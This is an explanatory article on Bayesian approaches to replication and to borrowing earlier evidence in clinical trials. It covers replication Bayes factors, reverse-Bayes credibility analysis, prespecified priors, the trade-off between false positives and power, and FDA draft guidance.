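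This does not contradict the pooled interval, because the interval summarises the evidence from both studies and the Bayes factor measures only how study 2 changed it. The posterior curve's height at zero was 0.09 after study 1 and 0.59 after study 2, which is 6.7 times as high. Ly and colleagues explain that the ratio of these two heights always equals the Bayes factor. Study 2 therefore made zero much more credible. But zero was 2.5 standard deviations from the centre of the curve after study 1, and after study 2 it was still 2.01 away, just outside the 95% interval.

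The order of the studies affects the replication Bayes factor but not the pooled estimate. If study 2 had come first and study 1 had been the replication, the pooled estimate would still be 0.18, but the replication Bayes factor would favour an effect by 4.1 to 1. Pooling treats the two studies alike, whereas the replication Bayes factor uses the second study to test the first study's finding. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues think unequal treatment often suits replications better, since researchers tend to run the two studies to different standards. They also cite a finding that researchers give too much weight to whichever evidence they saw last, particularly when a replication fails.

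*Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors* (2024) points out a limitation: the replication Bayes factor does not explicitly consider the original study's own evidence against "no effect". Ly and colleagues show how to include it:

Bayes factor from all the data = Bayes factor from the original study × replication Bayes factor

This formula requires a prior for the size of the effect before study 1. With a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, study 1 favours an effect by 4.0 to 1, and study 2 then favours no effect by 6.0 to 1. Together they favour no effect by 1.5 to 1. Someone who initially gave an effect of exactly zero a 50% probability would now give it 60%, even though the pooled interval excludes zero. The interval is calculated without giving zero any special status. That is more reasonable for a teaching method than for telepathy, where an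 effect of exactly zero is a more serious possibility.

Ly and colleagues use the same formula to calculate replication Bayes factors with ordinary software by dividing the Bayes factor for the combined data by the one for the original data. In one of their examples, 28 people putted golf balls. Those who heard that their ball was lucky made 65% of their putts, compared with 48% for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the Bayes factor for an effect was only 1.8. A replication with 124 people found a difference of two percentage points. The combined data favoured no effect by 3.1 to 1, so the replication data favoured no effect by 5.7 to 1.

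Earlier data can also make a new result more persuasive than it would be alone. Another of their examples concerns whether great apes look first where a person wrongly believes an object is. In one experiment, 20 of 30 apes did so, and the Bayes factor was 1.15, which is almost no evidence. In a second experiment, 17 of 22 did. That result favours an effect by about 6.9 to 1 on its own, but by 16 to 1 when the posterior from the first experiment is used as the prior. The first experiment could not show whether there was an effect, but it indicated how large any effect would be, and the second result matched that prediction. The figure of 16 is probably too high, because 29 of the 30 apes tested in the second experiment had also taken part in the first.

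The replication Bayes factor can mislead. If study 2 had found -0.60, the factor would have favoured the proponent by about 160 to 1, even though the effect was in the wrong direction. This is because both people would have predicted that result badly, but the sceptic's narrower prediction would have been worse. Ly and colleagues resolve this by restricting the proponent's prediction to effects in the original direction. With that restriction, the same result favours no effect by more than 500 to 1.

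### Deciding what the earlier claim was

A replication can support one version of a claim and contradict another. Leplaa, Rietbergen and Hoijtink (2024), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Replication Studies*, therefore ask researchers to decide which claim they want to replicate before judging whether it replicated. Their example is a study in which people marked two points on a graph, either close together, at a middle distance or far apart, and then rated the strength of their bonds with family and hometown. In the original study, the average rating fell from 5.61 to 5.23 to 4.86 as the distance grew, though Leplaa and colleagues had to reconstruct some of these figures. In the replication, the averages were 5.44, 5.31 and 5.31, and the differences were not significant.

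| Version of the claim | Bayes factor in the replication, against the claim being false |
|---|---|
| Ratings fall as distance grows | 2.1 in favour |
| Each step lowers them by at least about 0.2 | 9 against |
| Each difference lies within the original 95% interval | 4.4 in favour |

The last version has the strongest support but is also the least interesting. The original intervals were so wide that they included a difference of zero, so a replication that found no difference could easily agree with them. The replication Bayes factor has a similar weakness, because an imprecise original study yields a vague prediction, which is hard to refute decisively.

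### What a small or null result contributes

If researchers count significant results, study 2 counts as a failure. Leplaa and colleagues criticise this approach because it makes a replication with a p-value of 0.06 appear to contradict an original study with a p-value of 0.04, although the two results may hardly differ. If researchers instead use study 1 as the prior for study 2, the updated estimate is lower and more precise than study 1's, whether or not study 2's own interval includes zero.

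A null result is not necessarily evidence that there is no effect. Study 2's result is 6.1 times as probable under no effect as under a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.20 instead, this ratio, called the Bayes factor, is only 1.5. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against large effects but almost no evidence against small ones. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) recommends showing how the Bayes factor changes with the width of the prior, so that readers can see this difference.

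Kay, Nelson and Hekler (2016) argue in *Researcher-Centered Design of Statistics* that updating a prior with each new result makes small studies worth publishing. Their field, human-computer interaction, rewards new designs rather than replications. They searched the field's main digital library and found only 56 quantitative meta-analyses, three of them at the most prominent venues. Researchers who build new systems often test them on few people, and Kay and colleagues think that telling these researchers to recruit more means blaming the users of statistics for the tool's faults.

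They simulated research on progress bars in online surveys. A bar that moves quickly at first and slowly later raised the chance of finishing a survey from 50% to 61%, a log odds ratio of 0.45. Each of 100 simulated worlds had four experiments comparing this bar with no bar, and the fourth also tested a new bar that starts slowly. They analyzed each experiment both on its own and with the previous experiment's posterior for the known bar as its prior. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in the fourth experiment.

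| Comparison | People per group | Analysed alone | With the earlier posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bar with no bar | 100 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| New bar with no bar | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Known bar with no bar | 20 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| New bar with no bar | 20 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Estimates for the new bar improved even though no earlier experiment had tested it. Better knowledge of the known bar also improved comparisons between the two, and a sceptical prior for the new bar made extreme estimates less extreme. With 20 people per group, an experiment analysed alone could reach significance only if it estimated a log odds ratio of nearly 1.5, more than three times the true value. Kay and colleagues therefore want researchers running small studies to report a probability distribution for the effect, whether or not it includes zero, and they would not reject a paper for finding "no effect".

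The simulation assumes that every experiment is published, estimates the same effect and has no bias, so it supports publishing small studies only if journals also publish those with disappointing results. It also shows that updating cannot make up for having too few participants. The chain of four experiments with 20 people per group ended with an error of 0.36, while a single experiment with 100 per group had an error of 0.27.

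A critic could object that priors give researchers an excuse for weak studies. Suppose a third team in the invented example recruits 20 people, for a standard error of about 0.45, and uses the pooled result of 0.18 as its prior. The interval from the team's data alone would extend 0.88 either side of the estimate, but the interval calculated with the prior would extend only 0.17. That second interval would exclude zero if the 20 people showed any effect above -0.03, so the paper would look precise and positive even if they showed no effect. The prior also wouldn't fix a poor measure or a badly chosen control group.

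The objection is right about how such a paper would look, but the 20 people still supply 5 of the 130 units of precision in the result, or about 4%. The prior hides the study's weakness unless the team prints that share beside its own estimate, so that readers can see the result came almost entirely from elsewhere.

### Working backwards to the prior

Readers who cannot agree on a prior can work backwards from the result to find which priors would support each conclusion. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea to a 1950 book by I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception. If someone correctly guesses three random digits in a row, the result is 1,000 times as probable if the person has the power as if the guesses were luck. Anyone who thought the odds against the power were more than 1,000 to 1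 can remain unconvinced. Each side would still have to defend its choice of odds.

For estimates, Matthews (2018), in *Beyond 'significance'*, developed a version called the Analysis of Credibility. It takes a significant result and finds the sceptical prior, a normal curve centred on zero, that would be just strong enough to make the posterior interval touch zero. If L and U are the limits of the study's 95% interval, then 95% of that prior lies between -S and S, where

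S = (U - L)² ÷ (4 × √(U × L))

Study 1's interval runs from 0.108 to 0.892, so S is 0.784² ÷ (4 × 0.310), or 0.495. The corresponding prior has a standard deviation of 0.25. So study 1's result should not convince anyone who already believed that effects larger than about half a standard deviation were unlikely.

For a question in social science, outside evidence probably supports such a prior. In the large replication project covering 54 journals, the median replication had a correlation of 0.10, which is about 0.20 in standard-deviation units. Half of the sceptical prior's probability lies within 0.17 of zero, so the effects a sceptic expects are close in size to those typically found in replications.

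The same calculation for the pooled result of 0.18 gives an S of 0.75. Much weaker scepticism is now enough to make the result unconvincing, so adding study 2 has made the claim of an effect less credible, although the pooled interval still excludes zero.

Held and colleagues give an example in which further evidence had the opposite effect. The RECOVERY trial found that corticosteroids lowered the odds of death from Covid-19 by about 41%. To reject this result, a sceptic had to believe beforehand that reductions of more than 16% were unlikely. That prior is as strong as a hypothetical trial with 1,038 patients in each group and equal numbers of deaths, which would have been larger than the actual comparison. When they pooled RECOVERY with six other trials, the estimated reduction fell to 34%, but the benefit became harder to doubt because a sceptic now had to think reductions of more than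 12% unlikely.

The method can also challenge a non-significant result by finding an "advocacy" prior that would make the interval exclude zero. Study 2 would become convincing to someone whose earlier evidence placed the effect between 0 and 0.54. Because that range is wide, advocates of a modest effect can still readily defend their view after study 2.

Some findings are so new that no outside evidence exists. Such a finding passes Matthews's test if its estimate lies beyond S, the limit of the sceptical prior derived from the same data, which requires a p-value below 0.0127. *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005* (Held, 2018) also accounts for the uncertainty of the estimate, which lowers the threshold to 0.0056. Study 1's p-value is 0.0124, so it just passes Matthews's test but clearly fails Held's.

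A prior found by working backwards is openly a benchmark, to be compared with evidence from elsewhere, which a later study can provide. Statisticians have objected that working backwards allows "cheating", because a researcher can pick a prior to produce the desired conclusion. That would be a fair complaint if the researcher presented the prior as a belief held all along. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) describes a test that first finds a sceptical prior under which the original result is no longer compelling. The test then compares how well this prior and the original study's posterior predict the replication. If "compelling" means a Bayes factor above 3, the sceptical prior for study 1 has a standard deviation of 0.18, and it predicts study 2's result 4.8 times as well as study 1's posterior does. The replication therefore fails the test, because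 success requires study 2 to favour study 1's posterior by at least 3 to 1.

### Reporting results under several priors

A report can also show the results under priors that different readers might hold. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, did this for a British trial that compared neutron radiotherapy with conventional radiotherapy for pelvic cancers. By the interim analysis, 59 of the 151 patients had died, and the death rate with conventional treatment was about two thirds of the rate with neutrons. One prior came from interviews with ten clinicians and physicists, who were mildly optimistic about neutrons but wanted one-year survival to rise from 50% to 61.5% before they would recommend them routinely. The other came from earlier randomized trials, which had used different doses and strongly favoured conventional treatment.

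| Prior | Its weight, in deaths | Share of the information from the new trial | Probability that neutrons are worse | Probability of a worthwhile benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 94.5% | 0.2% |
| Expert opinion | 48 | 55% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Earlier trials | 138 | 30% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The probability that neutrons were harmful depended on the prior, but a worthwhile benefit was very improbable under every prior. The data monitoring committee approved the decision to stop recruiting, and someone who distrusted the earlier trials could accept it too. In GUSTO, by contrast, the conclusion about whether t-PA was worth its price depended on the prior.

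The column of weights is as useful as the conclusions because it shows that the earlier trials contributed more than twice as much information as the new one. A reader could not tell this from a probability of 99.9%. A report that uses a mixture prior can print the equivalent information, which is the starting and updated weights and the width of the vague part.

### Fixing the prior in advance

Bayes' rule allows researchers to work out a prior after seeing the data, but Cox warned that the result may then influence how they judge the other evidence. Fixing the prior in advance avoids this.

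Suppose a researcher sees study 2's estimate of 0.10, with an interval from -0.10 to 0.30, and then decides that effects of about 0.10, give or take 0.10, seem reasonable for this kind of treatment. Using that belief as the prior narrows the interval to between -0.04 and 0.24. If the result itself prompted the belief, the researcher has counted study 2 twice, and the narrower interval reflects no new information.

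A researcher can also go wrong by choosing which real evidence to use. Suppose there were three earlier studies, each as precise as study 1, with estimates of 0.50, 0.20 and -0.10. Using only one of them as the prior for study 2 gives a combined estimate of 0.18, 0.12 or 0.06, respectively, and only the interval around 0.18 excludes zero. Using all three gives 0.14, with an interval that just includes zero. A team that hoped for an effect could find reasons why the first study was the most relevant, and might sincerely believe them. Its paper would contain a defensible prior and a correct calculation, but readers would not know about the alternatives.

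A useful plan should therefore specify not only the prior distribution but also which studies qualify, how much weight they receive, how much between-study variation the analysis allows for, and what the team will do if the new data conflict with the prior. Spiegelhalter and colleagues accept that a prior may still change during a trial, for example if other researchers publish a related study. If the team has already set its rules for including studies, it can add the new one without making a choice that its own results might influence.

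Researchers who reanalyse a published study cannot choose a prior before seeing the data, because the result is already public. They can instead report results under a range of priors, or calculate which prior would change the conclusion. With either method, readers don't have to trust that the researchers chose a single prior without regard to the result.

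## Whether borrowing still helps when false positives must be limited

Even a prior that researchers fix in advance can make it too easy for an ineffective treatment to appear effective. This matters most in drug trials, where regulators normally limit the false positive rate, or type I error rate, to 2.5%. This rate is the chance of declaring a benefit when there is none. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect.

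### What the extra power costs

Suppose the team running study 2 declares an effect whenever the combined 95% interval lies above zero, which is equivalent to requiring a 97.5% probability that the effect is positive. Study 1's result is already known, so the decision depends only on study 2's result.

| Use of study 1 | Estimate that study 2 must reach | False positive rate | Power if the true effect is 0.20 |
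|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.196 | 2.5% | 52% |
| Mixture prior, equal starting weights | 0.162 | 5.3% | 65% |
| Half weight | 0.145 | 7.3% | 71% |
| Full weight | 0.094 | 17% | 86% |

Discounting study 1 reduces the false positive rate and the power together. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) points out that a discouraging prior has the opposite effect to an encouraging one. If study 1 had found no effect, using it at full weight would lower the false positive rate to 1.4% and the power to 42%.

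The team could bring the false positive rate back to 2.5% by requiring a higher probability before declaring an effect. With study 1 at full weight, the threshold would have to rise from 97.5% to 99.8%. Study 2's estimate would then have to reach 0.196 again, and the power would fall back to 52%, both the same as without study 1.

### Why no method of borrowing avoids the cost

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that this happens with every method of borrowing, including those that discount the earlier data when the studies conflict. Once study 1's result is fixed, any method amounts to a list of the study 2 results that count as success. If there is no effect, the probability of getting a result on that list can be at most 2.5%. The list that gives the most power contains every estimate above 0.196, because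 higher estimates favour a positive effect over none more strongly. A method that adds lower estimates to the list must remove higher ones to stay within the limit, and so loses power.

The proof requires a uniformly most powerful test, one with at least as much power as any other test with the same false positive rate, whatever the size of the real effect. Such tests exist for many one-sided questions, such as whether a response rate exceeds 20%, or whether one group's average is higher than another's when both groups are normally distributed with the same known variance. For two-sided questions and comparisons of two response rates, there is usually a best test only among "unbiased" tests, whose chance of a positive result is never lower when there is an effect than when there is none. The result also holds among those tests.

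Kopp-Schneider and colleagues give the example of a trial of 40 children that borrows from a trial in which 12 of 40 adults responded. The treatment is of interest only if its response rate in children exceeds 20%. Without borrowing, at least 13 children must respond for a positive result, which gives a false positive rate of 4.3%. The threshold falls to 12 if the adult data are given half weight, and to 11 if their weight is set by empirical Bayes. These lower thresholds raise the false positive rate to about 9% and 16%. If the true response rate is 30%, they also raise the power from 42% to 56% and 69%. Under a 5% limit on false positives, both methods must require 13 responders again, so the power returns to 42%.

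They also tried an artificial method that uses the adult data only if the two response rates match exactly. To keep the false positive rate below 5%, the trial had to count as a success with 12 responders, or with 16 or more, but not with 13, 14 or 15. Doctors would not accept that rule, and the method had much less power than ignoring the adult data.

A fair comparison is therefore between a borrowing method and an ordinary test with the same false positive rate, as *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) recommends. In the invented example, a team that did not know about study 1 could also reach a power of 86% by counting any estimate above 0.094 as evidence of an effect. Study 1 does not make the test better at distinguishing a real effect from no effect, but it may give a team that knows about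 it a reason to choose a more lenient test.

Some investigators accept a higher false positive rate. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on sepsis trials, describes a plan to use the results of the EUPHRATES trial as the prior for Tigris, a new trial of the same treatment. The investigators acknowledge that their false positive rate will exceed 5%, but argue that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power. In their view, anyone who objects to the higher rate is objecting to any prior that favours the treatment.

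Basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once, are a partial exception. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that no single test is the most powerful against every pattern of effects across the diseases, so borrowing between diseases can raise power for the patterns researchers consider most relevant. But most borrowing methods do not control false positives, and the paper suggests that a standard procedure for multiple tests may be better where control must be strict.

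### Mayo's argument from severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a reason to care about false positives that also applies outside drug regulation. Mayo holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. On the blog Error Statistics (2021), Mayo applies this to Bayesian trials, arguing that a 90% probability is poor evidence for a claim if the method that produced it would often give a false claim the same probability.

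In the invented example, if there were no effect, the claim of a positive effect would fail 97.5% of the time when the team analysed study 2 alone, but only 83% of the time when they used study 1 as the prior. By Mayo's standard, using that prior would therefore make study 2 a weaker test of the claim.

Mayo was responding to a 2020 paper by Ryan and colleagues, who wrote that strict Bayesians are unlikely to be interested in false positive rates, particularly when the prior already contains evidence of an effect. Mayo asks what they would say if they learned that this evidence came from studies that had high false positive rates themselves, which is a serious question because of publication bias.

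However, Mayo's standard does not show that the combined evidence is weak. The 83% figure covers only the test in study 2, but the claim also passed a test in study 1 that it would have failed 97.5% of the time if it were false. Supporters and critics of borrowing disagree mainly about whether that first test should count.

### Counting the first study as part of the test

Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, argue that the usual calculation of the false positive rate is artificial because it fixes the true value and the earlier data and lets only the new data vary. If researchers repeated all the studies with the same true value, the earlier results would vary too. Friede and Röver take the calculation to an extreme by also fixing the new data, which makes the chance of declaring an effect either 0 or 1, never 2.5%.

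If both studies in the invented example can vary, pooling them has a false positive rate of exactly 2.5%. Its power against an effect of 0.20 is 61%, compared with 52% for study 2 alone, so pooling increases power while staying within the limit. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues agree that a gain is possible when both studies can vary, but say this situation rarely occurs in practice because it would mean analysing the two studies as a single trial.

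The gain also depends on using study 1 whatever its result, but researchers tend to build on promising results. If they run study 2 only when study 1 is significantly positive, about 16% of the ineffective treatments that reach study 2 will pass it. Few ineffective treatments reach study 2, so only about one in 250 would pass both studies, compared with one in 1,600 without borrowing.

### Asking how many positive conclusions are wrong

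A false positive rate is how often trials reach a positive conclusion when there is no effect, so it doesn't account for any evidence that there is one. In its draft guidance, the FDA notes that Bayesians define the rate differently, as the share of positive conclusions that are wrong.

Suppose the true effect is either zero or 0.20, with both equally likely before study 1. Study 1's result is 7.4 times as probable under an effect of 0.20, so the probability of no effect falls from 50% to 12%. If the team then uses study 1 at full weight, 2.7% of its positive conclusions will be wrong. Without borrowing, only 0.7% will be wrong, but the team will miss a real effect 48% of the time instead of 14%. Someone who thinks missing an effective treatment is about as bad as approving an ineffective one would prefer to borrow.

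This calculation assumes that study 1 can be trusted. If study 1 were worthless as evidence, the probability of no effect would still be 50%, and 17% of the positive conclusions would be wrong. The choice therefore depends on how much one trusts study 1. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, who do not want to discourage borrowing, similarly suggest that whether the prior deserves trust matters more than whether borrowing helps under every possible true value.

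### Borrowing only the controls

The trade-off changes when researchers borrow control-group outcomes rather than a treatment effect. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, explain that accurate earlier data on controls can both lower the false positive rate and raise power. A better estimate of how patients do without the treatment reduces both false positives and false negatives.

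In the invented example, study 1 had about 50 controls and study 2 had about 200. The next table shows what happens if the team adds the old controls to the new ones at full weight and uses nothing else from study 1. The first column compares the true average for controls in study 2 with the average observed in study 1. Higher averages are better.

| Controls in study 2 | False positive rate | Power if the true effect is 0.20 |
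|---|---|---|
| 0.2 lower | 0.6% | 39% |
| The same | 2.0% | 56% |
| 0.2 higher | 5.4% | 73% |
| 0.5 higher | 17% | 90% |
| Any value, without borrowing | 2.5% | 52% |

When patients in the new study do better than the old controls did, the old controls make the treatment look better than it is. Calderazzo and colleagues note that the false positive rate can approach 100% as the difference grows. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) summarises a 2014 study by Viele and colleagues that found the same pattern. Borrowing reduced error and increased power when the outside data agreed with the new trial, but led to losses when they did not.

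These gains are consistent with the proof by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, because the 2.5% limit in the proof applies to the worst case. A method breaks that limit if its false positive rate is 2.0% when the controls match and 17% when they differ greatly, even if large differences almost never happen.

In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, written for Berry Consultants, a firm that designs trials with borrowed controls, the statistician Kert Viele questions whether the worst-case false positive rate is the right thing to limit. Viele compares the decision to a choice between two operations for patients of two types that doctors cannot tell apart. One operation kills 2.5% of both types. The other kills 0.5% of the first type and 4% of the second. The second operation has the higher maximum death rate, but it saves more lives if at least 43% of patients are of the first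 type. Viele concludes that borrowing controls can be the better choice for someone who wants fewer false positive conclusions.

Researchers can average the false positive rate over the plausible values of the control average instead of using the worst case. If study 1's posterior correctly describes those values, the average false positive rate in the example is exactly 2.5%, and the average power is 56%. Borrowing then increases power slightly without raising the average false positive rate.

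But this average is only as reliable as the distribution used to calculate it. Study 1's posterior accounts for chance but not for real differences between the studies, and Pocock's pairs of consecutive trials differed more often than chance would explain. If control outcomes also varied between studies with a τ of 0.20, the average false positive rate would be about 3.5%.

There is no equally simple result for borrowing a treatment effect. Study 1's posterior, which serves as the new study's prior, puts only a 0.6% probability on effects of zero or below, so an average over the whole prior barely reflects how the method performs when the treatment does not work. Researchers can average over only the effects of zero or below, but most of that probability lies close to zero, so the average false positive rate would still be well above 2.5%.

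Calderazzo and colleagues propose, as a compromise, borrowing in full for controls unless doing so would push the false positive rate past a preset cap. Friede and Röver object that researchers who expect the studies to differ should account for this in the model, for example by including between-study variation, rather than adjust the threshold for success. Their approach gives an estimate of the effect that better reflects the expected differences, but the cap still works if the researchers have misjudged how much studies vary.

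### What regulators accept

The FDA has long recognised this trade-off. Its 2010 guidance on medical devices allowed a less strict limit on false positives for trials that used prior information. According to Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, the agency has also accepted comparisons with historical controls in epilepsy, although the false positive rate of such comparisons could in theory reach 100%.

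The draft guidance of January 2026 extends this approach to drugs and biological products. It says the usual 2.5% limit may not be applicable or appropriate when a trial borrows information. The limit remains suitable for trials that use Bayesian methods for other purposes, such as changing the design as results come in, and it can be useful with priors that contain no outside evidence.

A company whose trial borrows can instead propose to declare success if the probability of a sufficient benefit exceeds a threshold. If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the FDA is willing to interpret that probability directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit means a 2% probability that the drug does not work. The threshold can reflect the seriousness of the disease, the availability of other treatments and the harm from each kind of wrong decision.

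The company and the agency must agree in advance that the usual limit on false positives does not apply. The company then reports the trial's power and its chance of reaching a correct conclusion, averaged over several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. It must also simulate conflicts between the prior and the new data, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new population.

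Informative priors need a strong justification. Companies have proposed them most often for trials in children and in rare diseases, where large trials are difficult. Companies should explain why a trial without borrowing is not feasible, why the earlier evidence is relevant, and how the new trial will still collect enough data of its own. The FDA usually expects data on individual patients, which would rule out many priors built from published summaries.

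The guidance also warns against using adult results at full weight in a trial of children, because the adult evidence alone would often meet the criterion for success. In the invented example, study 1 gives a 99.4% probability of a positive effect, so a team that used it at full weight and required 97.5% would have met its criterion before recruiting anyone for study 2.

According to BioPharm International (2026), the FDA took comments on the draft until 13 March 2026. The document was still a draft in October, when Friede and Röver cited it, and even a final version would not be binding.

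The European Medicines Agency has given less specific advice. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues say its 2018 paper on applying adult evidence to children is open to Bayesian methods but gives no explicit guidance on higher false positive rates. In November 2026, Viele referred to a forthcoming paper from the agency on the subject.

The main trial of Rebyota, an approved bowel treatment, borrowed from an earlier trial. Both trials compared the product with a placebo, so the company borrowed evidence about the treatment's effect. Borrowing this kind of evidence raises the false positive rate whenever the earlier result was encouraging. But the FDA considers evidence from randomized comparisons safer to borrow than historical controls, because it usually depends on fewer and more plausible assumptions.
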